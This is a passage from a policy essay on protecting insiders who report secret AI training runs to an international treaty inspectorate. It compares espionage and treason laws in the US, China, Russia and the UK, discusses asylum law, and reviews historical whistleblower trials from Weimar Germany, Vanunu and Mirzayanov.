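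Some of this damage looks avoidable. The treaty could forbid stings that imitate the reporting channel, assign stings to a separate body, and promise immunity to a participant who reports before anyone has identified him. A fixed office would also help, since an insider who reports at a known building has less reason to doubt who is receiving the report. Nobody has tried these rules on an AI treaty, so we can only guess how much fear would remain.

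Interviews raise a similar problem of trust. Both Scher's paper and the November treaty draft would let inspectors interview researchers, and both say that the researcher's home state might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official from the home state would protect a researcher from bullying by foreigners, but would also make it almost impossible for her to report that state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the better arrangement of holding interviews in neutral places under guarantees of privacy and safety. It also rates whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees and channels "robust to intense state surveillance" as highly feasible in less than a year. That is enough time to rent offices and hire staff, but building a channel that can withstand intense surveillance is much harder, as Baker and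 colleagues' objections to encrypted messaging make clear.

The agreement among these proposals is less reassuring than it looks because the same few people wrote many of them. Scher wrote or co-wrote both papers on verification and the November draft. He also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, which relies mainly on hardware but counts access to personnel among the components of verification. Miles Brundage worked on that report and on Baker and colleagues' paper. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) identifies only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI. It adds that an international programme could help even before anyone used it, since a government deciding whether to cheat would have to consider that somebody might talk.

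### The engineer's visit in peace, crisis and war

In a peacetime version of the engineer's case, the secret job is running on her 10,000 chips and Baker and colleagues' scheme is in force. Her site has 300 staff, and every week a bus takes 25 of them to an inspectorate office across town. They leave their phones at the door and spend 40 minutes each in a private room.

Her turn comes every 12 weeks. The job needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, but just under three days to pass 10^24, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. She could easily be too late to stop it. But if a dozen people on the site know about the job, on average one of them is on the bus each week, and the inspectorate needs only one of them to speak.

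Suppose she reads the declaration, says it is false and describes the run. Her visit ends when everyone else's does. The inspectorate finds no mention of the run in its confidential files and asks for a challenge inspection. Her manager has a day to delete the evidence, but inspectors can compare power records with the hospital traffic the site claims to serve, and question the other eleven people.

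The visits have hidden the insider among 300 people, but the inspection narrows the suspects to the 12 who knew about the job. The inspectorate can't disguise her tip by mixing in random challenge inspections, because Article X allows challenge inspections only in response to credible information. Letting the government assume that a satellite was responsible wouldn't protect her either. Satellites can't see which job a chip is doing, so the security service would look for a person. In peacetime she at least has a fair chance of leaving the country before it finds her.

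Suppose troops are on the border but nobody has fired. The government postpones all visits for a month because of a security alert, just long enough for the run to reach 10^25. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, or presume that a state which refuses has something to hide. Such a rule would be powerful in quiet times, but in a crisis the government has a respectable excuse, because it may sincerely want to keep people who run sensitive computers away from a building full of foreigners.

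It might instead keep the bus running and take the dozen off the list, saying that they are needed on site. This would be risky if the inspectorate kept good records. About four of the dozen would be due for a visit in an average month, and the inspectorate might notice that the absentees all came from one team. So the visits could still produce a warning in a crisis, even if nobody who knew the secret attended.

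When war breaks out, the government expels the inspectorate's staff, or the inspectorate evacuates them. The scheme then fails at its first step, the private conversation, because the equal-length visits stop and nobody can safely show the engineer a declaration. Harack and colleagues distinguish between methods that a state can use alone, such as satellites and spying, and methods that need the other side's cooperation. The secured office needs that cooperation. Baker and colleagues accept that a whistleblower programme could exist without the accused state's cooperation, but say that the practices that make it effective could not.

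In wartime, only the electronic channel remains, and it had been rejected for closely watched staff in peacetime. If an insider uses it anyway and her message gets through, nobody can inspect the site, so her story can't be confirmed and she can't be paid a reward. No guard will honour her safe-conduct paper. Her government, already under attack, has little to fear from a finding that it mistreated her. Article X contains no special rules for war between its members, although that is when an insider would need them most.

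An inspectorate could prepare for this while its office was still open. It could bring forward a final round of visits as soon as a crisis began, and it could give every visitor a private phrase to memorise so that it could recognise a genuine employee who got in touch later. Since every visitor would have one, knowing a phrase would incriminate nobody. A correct phrase would show that a message came from a real employee, or from someone who had forced her to reveal the phrase, but not that the message was true.

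### Could a neutral country keep the office open?

Scher and Thiergart's neutral interview rooms suggest a way to keep some of this going. Officials from a country outside the war could take over the office in the engineer's city. The government would find it harder to call them enemy agents, and her report need not go straight to the other side. (The neutral officials would need permission to hold information back. Under the November draft they could not, if the enemy were China or the United States.)

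Her government would still have to send the bus, since no one else can. It might agree if it feared that the enemy had a secret programme and could get visits there in return. Two countries that were both keeping the treaty would have good reason to make this bargain, and a neutral go-between would make it easier. A cheating country would have more to lose from the visits and could use the war as an excuse to end them.

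Alternatively, the office could be in the neutral country itself. The police could not raid it, and someone who reached it could ask for asylum on the spot. The engineer probably couldn't get there while the war lasted. Even if she did, her relatives would still be at home, where the police could reach them despite the protection of Article X.

Other insiders' jobs take them abroad. A purchasing agent may spend much of the war in neutral capitals looking for chips, a diplomat may be arranging the payments, and a technician may work at a data centre that the government rents overseas. Any of them could visit the office without making a special trip. They could tell the inspectorate about hardware that their government had secretly bought or rented, but probably not what was running on the 10,000 chips it had declared.

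## What treason and secrecy laws say about reporting to a treaty body

Suppose the engineer reaches the inspectorate's office in a neutral country and hands over the logs of the secret training run. Her citizenship largely determines whether she has committed treason, a lesser crime or no crime. The table gives the most serious charge that would plausibly apply if she were American, Chinese, Russian or British and her government treated the logs as secret.

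| Country | Offence | Maximum in peacetime | Maximum in wartime | Is an international inspectorate a forbidden recipient? | Public-interest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Delivering defence information to aid a foreign government | Life, or death for certain subjects | Death | Not by name, but its foreign staff can be | None |
| China | Supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad | Death | Death | Yes, like any organisation outside China | None |
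| Russia | Treason | Life | Life | Yes, by name | None |
| United Kingdom | Disclosing protected information | Life | Life | Only through a link to a foreign power, or if ministers designate it | None |

A public-interest defence would let her argue in court that the value of the disclosure outweighed the harm.

### The United States

The American Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. In peacetime there is no enemy, so the engineer could not have committed treason. In wartime a prosecutor would have to prove that she meant to side with the enemy, which would be hard if she had reported a treaty violation to a neutral office. The minimum penalty is five years in prison, as JURIST's *Russia opens unprecedented number of treason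 cases in 2023* (2023) notes, and the maximum is death.

Prosecutors would find the Espionage Act of 1917 much easier to use, because it does not require disloyalty. Under the section on *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, she could get up to ten years for wilfully giving defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it". The more serious section, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, covers giving it to a foreign government or any of its officials or citizens. It applies if she had "intent or reason to believe" that the information would be used to injure the United States *or* to the advantage of a foreign nation. Proof that the United States was breaking a treaty would be an advantage to its treaty partners, so good intentions towards her own country might not protect her.

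In peacetime, the more serious section allows the death penalty only if the disclosure led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned certain subjects, such as nuclear weapons, war plans or a major weapons system. A military AI system might count as a major weapons system. In wartime, a separate clause allows the death penalty for communicating any defence information that might be useful to the enemy, but only if the insider intended the enemy to receive it. A wartime case would therefore depend heavily on whether the enemy sat on the inspectorate's board and whether she knew that.

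The lesser offence covers disclosure to someone "not entitled to receive it", so it would no longer fit her report if Congress passed a law entitling the inspectorate to receive evidence of violations. Without such a law, she could point out that a 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking. But the Espionage Act protects defence information whether or not anyone classified it properly, so this would not by itself acquit her.

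If a private company is running the secret job without any government classification, the logs could be trade secrets, and passing them on to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they go to a lawyer or to an American federal, state or local official.

### China

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or individual outside the country. An inspectorate with its headquarters abroad is plainly such an organisation. The offence applies in peacetime, and the recipient need not be an enemy. The usual sentence is five to ten years, rising to life in especially serious cases, and Article 113 permits the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave.

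Even if the engineer's employer had never marked the logs secret, they would probably still count as "intelligence". China's Supreme People's Court has interpreted that term to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, similarly covers documents and data that relate to national security and interests but are not state secrets.

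In wartime, she would also risk an espionage charge under Article 110, which covers pointing out bombing targets to the enemy. If the enemy bombed the data centre after her report, a prosecutor might argue that she had identified it as a target.

Article 111 covers only *unlawful* supply, so a Chinese law could authorise reports to the inspectorate. But the state whose programme she was reporting would have to pass that law. The state-secrets law also makes it harder for her to escape, because people with access to secrets need official approval to travel abroad.

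### Russia

Russia's treason law is the plainest of the four. Its parliament restated the offence in July 2022 in *Федеральный закон от 14.07.2022 № 260-ФЗ* (Federal Law 260-FZ). Article 275 of the Criminal Code now makes it treason for a citizen to hand state secrets learned through work, study or service to "a foreign state, an international or foreign organisation, or their representatives". The engineer's report fits this definition almost word for word. The penalty was 12 to 20 years in prison until April 2023, when Vladimir Putin signed a law adding life imprisonment, as Interfax's *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason* reported. The article sets no heavier penalty for wartime.

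Article 275 also bans helping foreigners in activities "directed against the security" of Russia. Grammatically, that phrase applies to the ban on help, not the ban on handing over secrets, so a prosecutor may not need to show that the inspectorate was hostile. But a note from a Russian local administration, *Условия наступления уголовной ответственности за государственную измену*, describes every form of treason as hostile activity against the country's security. A defence lawyer could use that reading to argue that enforcing a treaty Russia had signed was not hostile.

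He could also point out that Russia's constitution gives ratified treaties priority over ordinary statutes, and that its law on state secrets forbids the government to classify violations of the law by state bodies. Together these provisions look almost like a public-interest defence, but a cautious defendant might conclude that they would not get him acquitted. According to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) page *Treason*, a lawyer told the agency that the last known acquittal in a treason case was in 1999.

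Law 260-FZ made several other changes that affect an insider:

- A citizen who keeps up a confidential relationship with an international organisation, in order to help it act against Russia's security, can get three to eight years even if no secret changes hands.
- Gathering or passing information that an enemy could use against Russian forces is espionage during an armed conflict. An international organisation can count as the enemy if it opposes Russia in that conflict.
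- Someone with access to secrets who knowingly breaks a travel ban by leaving the country can get up to three years. Illegally taking secret files abroad carries up to four.

The engineer would break the travel ban before speaking to an inspector. Safe-conduct papers like those promised in Article X would therefore conflict directly with Russian law.

Russian law exempts a person who has committed treason from punishment if they voluntarily tell the authorities in time to help prevent further damage. An engineer who regretted her report could therefore avoid punishment by confessing it to the security service, and perhaps by helping it find out who else had talked. An inspectorate should keep in mind that a Russian source has this incentive to confess.

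The April 2023 law also made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, for Russians to cooperate with international bodies "to which Russia is not a party", according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Law Targets International Criminal Court* (2023). That would not cover the inspectorate while Russia belonged to the treaty, but it might if Russia withdrew, which is quite likely in a war.

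### The United Kingdom

British law gives the engineer her best chance, but reporting would still be far from safe. Under section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023*, she could face life in prison for disclosing protected information if she acted for a purpose that she knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the country's "safety or interests", and if there was a link to a foreign power.

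The Act's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments, their agencies and their governing parties, but not international organisations. A report to an independent inspectorate might therefore fall outside section 1. But collaborating with a foreign power or intending to benefit one is enough to establish a link, and an indirect relationship can be enough. If the inspectorate passed everything it received to Washington and Beijing, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires, a prosecutor could argue that the insider was informing two foreign governments. Under a two-party treaty, the link would need little argument.

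A prosecutor who could not prove a link to a foreign power could fall back on the Official Secrets Act 1989, which does not require one. The Act creates offences of disclosing information in six categories, as the House of Commons Library explains, and covers civil servants and government contractors. The maximum sentence is two years. Whether an insider faced a maximum of two years or life could thus depend on how the treaty's drafters had set up the inspectorate's board and filing system. In wartime, a prosecutor could also use the Treason Act 1351, which still punishes helping the sovereign's enemies. Its maximum sentence has been life since Parliament abolished the death penalty for treason in 1998.

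Section 3 of the 2023 Act, which covers assisting a foreign intelligence service, has a defence for people who act under a public legal obligation or in accordance with an agreement to which the United Kingdom is a party. A Rotblat-style duty to report would fit this defence. Sections 1 and 2 have no equivalent, and disclosing a trade secret to a foreign power under section 2 carries up to 14 years in prison.

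Parliament widened section 1 in 2026. Under the *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, as amended in committee, ministers can designate a body if they reasonably believe it has been involved in threats from a foreign power and think designation is necessary for the country's safety or interests. Disclosing protected information for a designated body then counts the same as disclosing it for a foreign power. Accepting a reward from such a body is also an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

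The first designations, in July 2026, were of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, an Islamist group and a Russian volunteer corps, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026). The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) gives a foreign intelligence service, a mercenary group and a network of saboteurs as examples, so ministers evidently did not have treaty inspectors in mind. But the definition of a threat includes obtaining protected information, so a government that accused the inspectorate of spying could try to designate it. In an emergency, the designation could last up to 40 days before Parliament voted. The inspectorate could appeal, but by then the insider's report might be out of date.

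### Lawful channels for classified complaints

An American with a complaint about secret work does not have to break the law to make it. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The steps are roughly these:

1. The insider gives the inspector general the classified evidence.
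2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible.
3. If it is, it goes to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the insider can go to the committees directly after giving notice and following instructions on how to protect the secrets.

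Later rules forbid an agency to fire such a person or revoke their security clearance as punishment. The route works well if a rogue agency is hiding a training run from the president or Congress. A committee can question officials in secret and threaten to cut off the agency's funding.

This channel works much less well if the president ordered the run and the committees already know. An urgent concern cannot be a difference of opinion about policy, and officials might describe a wartime decision to break an AI treaty as a policy matter. Even if the committees agreed with the engineer, nothing in the channel would entitle her or them to tell a foreign inspectorate.

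Britain has the same problem. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would protect whistleblowers who break the secrecy laws. According to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government was not considering such a reform and pointed to established channels for intelligence staff. Those channels let the state correct its own violations without revealing anything to an enemy, but they give a treaty partner no reason to believe that the violations have been corrected.

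### AI whistleblower laws

The new laws for AI whistleblowers mostly concern companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks at large AI developers. They can report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A draft described in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) set the threshold for catastrophic danger at more than 100 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the casualty figure to more than 50.

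SB 53 is almost useless to the engineer because it does not list an international inspectorate among those she may report to, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Whether a secret run that breaches a treaty is lawful would be disputed, but even if it were unlawful, a California statute could not protect her from a federal espionage charge.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025 to protect disclosures about security vulnerabilities and threats to public health and safety. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an employee whose company retaliated could get her job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs. The bill does not appear to have become law. Even if it had, it would not have helped the engineer, because it protects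 only reports made inside the company or to the government. Its remedies are also all for people who have lost a job, and the engineer is mainly worried about prison.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU whistleblower directive leaves national laws on classified information unchanged. A hidden military training run in a member state would fall under both exceptions.

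These gaps are understandable, because legislators were thinking of companies that hide dangers from governments. An AI treaty also has to deal with governments that hide dangers from each other, and extending laws written for companies will not do that. A treaty would need its own implementing law that names the inspectorate as a lawful recipient of disclosures and overrides the espionage statutes.

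### Should conscience be a defence?

The Tshwane Principles on national security and the public's right to information are the fullest statement of what such a law might contain. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres published them in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. Under the principles, an official who reports wrongdoing to an independent oversight body would be safe from punishment if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information showed wrongdoing. This would apply whatever her motive, and she would not have to prove the allegation. If she were prosecuted for going outside the protected channels, she could still argue in her defence that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy.

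Under the principles, a state should also not keep secret that it has nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, although it may keep secret how it makes them and what they can do. An AI treaty could borrow this distinction, which is close to the limits that Baker and colleagues would put on insiders' disclosures.

The Tshwane Principles bind no state. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, made more modest proposals in *Protection of official data* (2020). Its 33 recommendations included some on disclosures in the public interest. The Commission could not be sure that the 1989 Act was compatible with the right to free expression, as the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg explained in the Law Gazette. It wanted a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints, but the government rejected the defence.

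Supporters reply that the defence works well enough in similar countries. An opinion piece, PoliticsHome's *Without protections, spy law reform will criminalise journalists and civil servants*, points out that Australia, Canada and New Zealand all have some form of it. Canada's example is less encouraging for treaty drafters, because its defence covers unauthorised disclosure by people permanently bound to secrecy, but not the separate crime of giving protected information to a foreign entity. An association of foreign powers counts as a foreign entity, and a treaty inspectorate might well count as one too, in which case the defence would not cover that crime when an insider reports to it.

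Governments have a serious case for refusing a public-interest defence, especially in wartime. An engineer who sees one computing job does not know whether it designs air defences, whether the enemy has already broken the treaty, or whether her government has told the inspectorate about the job in confidence. If she is wrong, soldiers and civilians may die, and a trial two years later cannot undo that. The defence would also let paid spies claim that they acted from conscience. To rebut that claim, prosecutors might have to explain in court exactly what damage the disclosure did, which would confirm the secret and reveal more. The state would drop some cases to avoid this, and some guilty people would go free.

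If an open society excuses people who report its violations while a police state executes them, the inspectorate will learn mostly about the open society's violations. The treaty then constrains the country that was more willing to obey it. An elected government at war could reasonably say that voters, not an individual employee, should decide whether to accept that risk.

I find no good answer to this objection when a report goes straight to the enemy, and I think most legislators wouldn't either. But it is weaker against a narrow report to a neutral body that keeps it sealed, if the report contains no location or technical method and goes out only after a second source has confirmed it. Much of the harm depends on who receives the information and how much they receive, and a treaty can control both. The asymmetry is harder to remove. Reciprocal legal protection won't remove it, because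 Russia and China could enact the same wording as Britain and apply it quite differently.

### Is prosecution the same as persecution?

If no court at home will excuse the engineer, she may ask for asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention would protect her only if she was outside her own country and feared persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Fear of ordinary prosecution is not enough, and the UN refugee agency's handbook distinguishes refugees, who are victims or potential victims of injustice, from fugitives from justice.

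Every state may punish people who betray its secrets, so a treason charge does not by itself decide an insider's asylum claim. Officials would look at why her government charged her and how it handled the case. She would have a stronger claim if the government had ignored similar leaks by people it favored, tried her in secret, or sought a punishment far out of proportion to the harm. EU asylum law expressly treats disproportionate or discriminatory prosecution as a possible form of persecution.

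She must also connect the danger to one of the five grounds, most obviously political opinion. American appeals judges have accepted that exposing official corruption can express a political opinion even if the person belongs to no party, and reporting that one's government has broken an AI treaty looks at least as political. A defector who sold the logs for money might face the same prison sentence but have a much weaker claim, because his government would be punishing him for the sale rather than for a political opinion.

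The convention excludes people who have committed a serious *non-political* crime before arriving. This objection to her claim is easier to meet, because lawyers usually class treason and espionage as political offences. For the same reason, many extradition treaties let a country refuse to send such suspects back.

Refugee law can therefore protect some insiders, but none can be sure of that protection in advance. The engineer would have to leave first, perhaps illegally, and then persuade a foreign official that her country was using its secrecy law to persecute her. The host country might be an ally of the one she had fled. Article X would spare her this uncertainty by promising asylum for the reporting itself.

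### How often states use these laws

Statutes give the maximum penalty, not the chance of receiving it. Russia illustrates how far the two can diverge. A group of Russian lawyers called Team 29 found, in *История государственной измены, шпионажа и государственной тайны в современной России*, that courts convicted about 100 people of treason or espionage between 1997 and 2017, or roughly five a year. According to the EUAA, there were around 360 convictions in 2024 and another 224 in the first half of 2025. (The later totals include confidential cooperation, which became a crime only in 2022, so part of the increase comes from the new offence.)

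The war also shortened treason and espionage trials, from an average of more than six months to less than two. Military courts, which generally do not publish defendants' names, handed down 230 of the 536 convictions between February 2022 and December 2024. One man received a 13-year sentence for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military.

Few of these defendants seem to have resembled the engineer. The most common treason charge was siding with the enemy, which typically meant cooperating with Ukraine, trying to join its army or committing sabotage. The rising number of convictions shows that Russian prosecutors have become more willing to use the law, but not how they would treat someone who had written to an inspectorate that Russia had agreed to admit. Conviction counts in all four countries also leave out any engineer who looked up the penalty and decided to say nothing.

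## People tried for exposing secret weapons work

The closest precedent for the engineer's case is Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, and an Allied control commission inspected factories and barracks to check that Germany complied. The army hid weapons, trained extra soldiers and built up an air arm anyway, sometimes with the government's knowledge and sometimes without it. Germany was a republic with elections and a lively press, and it had signed the treaty, but its supreme court, the Reichsgericht, convicted people of treason for revealing the violations.

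### Walter Bullerjahn and the Allied inspectors

Walter Bullerjahn worked for the Berlin-Karlsruhe works, a company with a factory on the edge of Berlin. In December 1925 the Reichsgericht sentenced him to 15 years' penal servitude for betraying the factory's secrets to the control commission for money, according to the Hawera Star's *High Treason* (1925). His information had supposedly led to an inspection with serious political consequences. The court heard the case in closed session.

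The case against Bullerjahn relied heavily on a secret witness, who was revealed in 1928 to be Baron von Gontard, a director of the company. According to the Auckland Star's *German Dreyfus* (1933), the baron had told the prosecutor that British members of the commission had told him Bullerjahn gave away the hidden arms. In 1930 Bullerjahn's mother waited outside the church where the baron's daughter was getting married and shouted at him to give her back her son. The court reopened the case in November 1932, and this time the baron had to testify in public. His story no longer matched what he had said seven years earlier, and the judges acquitted Bullerjahn, who had served six years.

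The judges acquitted him because the evidence was flimsy, so the acquittal did not establish that an employee who really had told the commission about illegal weapons would have been innocent.

The case also raises the question of whether an inspectorate should publicly clear people wrongly accused of being its sources. If the baron was telling the truth, the inspectors had gossiped about their source, but if he wasn't, the commission may have known that an innocent man was in prison. However, once an inspectorate starts clearing people, its silence about a defendant suggests that he really was a source. The safest policy is probably never to comment on anyone, even though this denies help to the wrongly accused, as Bullerjahn may have been.

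### Why an illegal secret was still a secret

Most of the surviving arguments come from trials of journalists. Prosecutors had two laws from the Kaiser's time. Section 92 of the criminal code punished anyone who published news that the state had to keep from other governments for the "good of the Reich", and the Espionage Act of 1914 punished the betrayal of military secrets. The journalists replied that they were serving the good of the Reich, because Germany needed to reconcile with its neighbours and the army was sabotaging that effort.

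The chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, at first partly agreed with them, according to Tscheu (2026) in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*. He advised in 1922 that revealing an illegal arms dump was not in itself treason, since Germany's real interest lay in carrying out the treaty as fully as it could. It became treason only if the report implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the violation. This offered some protection to a person exposing a rogue officer, but it would not have protected the engineer, whose government ordered the secret training run.

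In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. That August the Reichsgericht tried Walter Oehme, a journalist who had sent reports of army recruitment and a secret meeting about border defence to news services with foreign customers. It gave him a year in prison. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The treaty bound Germany as a state towards other states. Criminal law bound individual Germans. A breach of the first therefore gave nobody permission to break the second.
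2. What had to stay secret depended on the good of the Reich. The court had ruled in 1884 that this was a question of fact, not of law, and it concerned Germany's position abroad.
3. A judge would settle that question with the help of experts, mostly ones the government proposed, because the government was best placed to know what would hurt the country.
4. It hardly mattered whether a report was true. A false one could also give France a pretext to attack, so truth affected only the sentence.

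The third step hurt the defense most, because the court was asking the government whether the government's own violation should stay secret, and the government was likely to say yes.

A later ruling, of 8 April 1929, summarised the doctrine in a paragraph printed in *Spionagegesetz* (1931). The ruling held that the Treaty of Versailles did not determine what Germany had to keep secret for its defence, and did not give any individual German the right to reveal violations to a foreign government if that might endanger the country's military security. An insider who reports a violation to another treaty party is also revealing it to a foreign government.

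A few lawyers disagreed. Walther Schücking, an eminent scholar of international law, submitted an opinion in 1928 that the Treaty of Versailles took precedence over German criminal law. He wrote it for the trial of Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob, whose paper had covered a ferry accident in which 80 soldiers drowned. Jacob claimed that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the treaty barred the army from training. The court found the claim false and sentenced both men to nine months in a fortress, the mildest form of imprisonment, but an amnesty spared them from serving it.

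The court also faulted the two men for publishing before they had told the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such reports, and according to the ministry's notes, the minister admitted that this had been a problem under his predecessor. The judges thought this irrelevant because the two men hadn't tried to report. The ruling meant that they had to complain first to the ministry they were accusing, and the domestic reporting channel in Article X has the same problem.

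Historians have usually blamed these judgments on right-wing judges who despised the republic, but Tscheu thinks this is too simple. She shows that the court generally followed the foreign ministry, which worked for reconciliation for most of the 1920s, and that even liberal newspapers accepted the Oehme verdict. If she is right, treaty drafters face a harder problem, because a healthy democracy might avoid extremist judges but could still have mainstream judges who defer to a frightened government, especially in wartime. Tscheu also reports that most pacifist journalism was inaccurate, though she relies partly on records from the ministries it embarrassed.

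### The Weltbühne trial

On 12 March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer who wrote under a pseudonym. According to the summary by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in BGH (1992), Kreiser wrote that a coastal department of the airline Lufthansa was a navy unit in disguise. He described a testing department at a Berlin airfield as its equivalent on land, and said it had recently moved and changed its name to mislead a curious member of parliament. He added that each department had 30 to 40 aircraft and that not all of them were always in Germany, which hinted at the army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union.

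The foreign ministry stalled the prosecution for more than two years because it worried that convicting such prominent people would weaken Germany's position at the disarmament conference due to open in Geneva in 1932. But it was losing influence to the defence ministry, and the trial took place behind closed doors in November 1931. The judges refused to hear the 19 witnesses the defence had called.

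The military's expert confirmed to the court that both departments were disguised military units, that they had the number of aircraft Kreiser had given, and that some of those aircraft had been abroad for military purposes. The court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. It reasoned that foreign intelligence services could use the details to place agents, and that foreign armies could take the details into account in their plans. It also held that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public. In the court's view, a citizen owed loyalty to his own country and could press for the law to be carried out only through that country's authorities.

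The verdict confirmed what the government had been denying. The New York Evening Post pointed out that the court had effectively proved the charge that German civil aviation was a way round the treaty. But a conviction alone is weak evidence of a violation, because the same court had convicted Oehme, Küster and Jacob for reports it considered false. An inspectorate would also need the court's written reasons, which a state that tries people in secret can keep secret too.

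Kreiser fled to France and published accounts of the trial there. Ossietzky stayed, entered prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December, after 227 days. The Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to a concentration camp. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while in custody and died in May 1938 of the effects of his detention. The second imprisonment wasn't a sentence for the article, and the Nazis had many other reasons to hate him. Still, an insider who estimates her likely penalty is guessing how the current government would treat her, and later governments will also have her name on file.

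### What later German courts and lawmakers did

Around 1990 Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit her father. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice refused in 1992. The federal judges said they were not allowed to examine the old doctrine, because German procedure lets courts reopen a final judgment for new facts or a corrupt judge, but not for legal errors.

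The remaining question was whether there were new facts. Ossietzky-Palm argued that the French army had known about the aircraft all along, so there was no secret to betray. The BGH replied that she had to show that foreign governments already knew the particular details for which the court had convicted Ossietzky, not just that they knew about the secret air force in general. The best evidence her historians could find was a French intelligence report dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article, and the French archive told one of them that the records he wanted were not open.

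In July 1926, Germany made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, to build military aircraft or give forbidden military flight training, so the treaty's ban was already part of German criminal law when Kreiser wrote. Ossietzky-Palm also argued that the judges of 1931 knew this and didn't mention it, but the federal judges didn't accept that this justified a new trial. A state that joins an AI treaty could likewise make forbidden training runs a crime and still imprison an engineer who reports one. To protect the engineer, its law must also permit reporting, as Rotblat wanted.

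German legislators have since done part of this. Tscheu (2024), in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*, quotes section 93 of today's criminal code, which says that facts are not state secrets if they breach an international arms limit and Germany is hiding them from its treaty partners. She concludes that the articles of the 1920s would no longer be punishable. But section 97a still treats a person as a traitor if they pass such an illegal secret to a foreign power and thereby seriously endanger Germany's external security. Someone in Kreiser's position could therefore publish today, but someone who told a rival's inspectors, as in Bullerjahn's case, might still go to prison. It is also unclear whether a cap on training runs would count as an arms limit.

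### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. Before he lost his job in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. In September 1986 he gave them to the Sunday Times in London and described the underground plant where he had worked, which extracted plutonium for weapons. Nuclear scientists who examined the material for the newspaper concluded that Israel could have made 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought.

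The newspaper rightly took weeks to check his story, which he spent alone in a strange city. An agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, befriended him under the name Cindy. On 30 September she persuaded him to fly to Rome with her, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. The Sunday Times published its report on 5 October without knowing where he was. He made his abduction public by writing on his palm that he had been hijacked in Rome and pressing it to the window of a police van.

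Prosecutors charged Mordechai Vanunu with treason and espionage, and a court in Jerusalem tried him in secret. In March 1988 it sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full sentence, including nearly 12 years in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has repeatedly renewed orders that bar him from leaving the country or talking to foreigners without permission, and he has gone back to prison for breaking them.

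Israel was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still isn't. The secret Vanunu revealed was therefore not a treaty violation, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had no right to enter the plant he described. His trial can't show how Israeli judges would treat someone who reported a breach of an agreement Israel had accepted, but it shows that a democracy may call it treason to give a secret to a newspaper in a friendly country. Publication in the Sunday Times also made the secret available to Israel's neighbours, and Israel was formally still at war with most of them.

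His capture is the more useful part of the case for treaty drafters. Vanunu had already got out with his evidence, which is what Article X would help an insider do. He was in most danger between handing it over and seeing it confirmed, when silencing him might still have stopped the story. An inspectorate would need a safe place for an informant to stay during that period, and would have to persuade a lonely and frightened person to remain there.

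### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov had spent more than two decades at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. He later ran the department that kept foreign spies from detecting its work, so he knew more about that work than most of his colleagues did. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had created a nerve agent more powerful than any previously known. Mirzayanov also talked to an American newspaper, the Baltimore Sun. The agent belonged to a new family that later became famous as Novichok.

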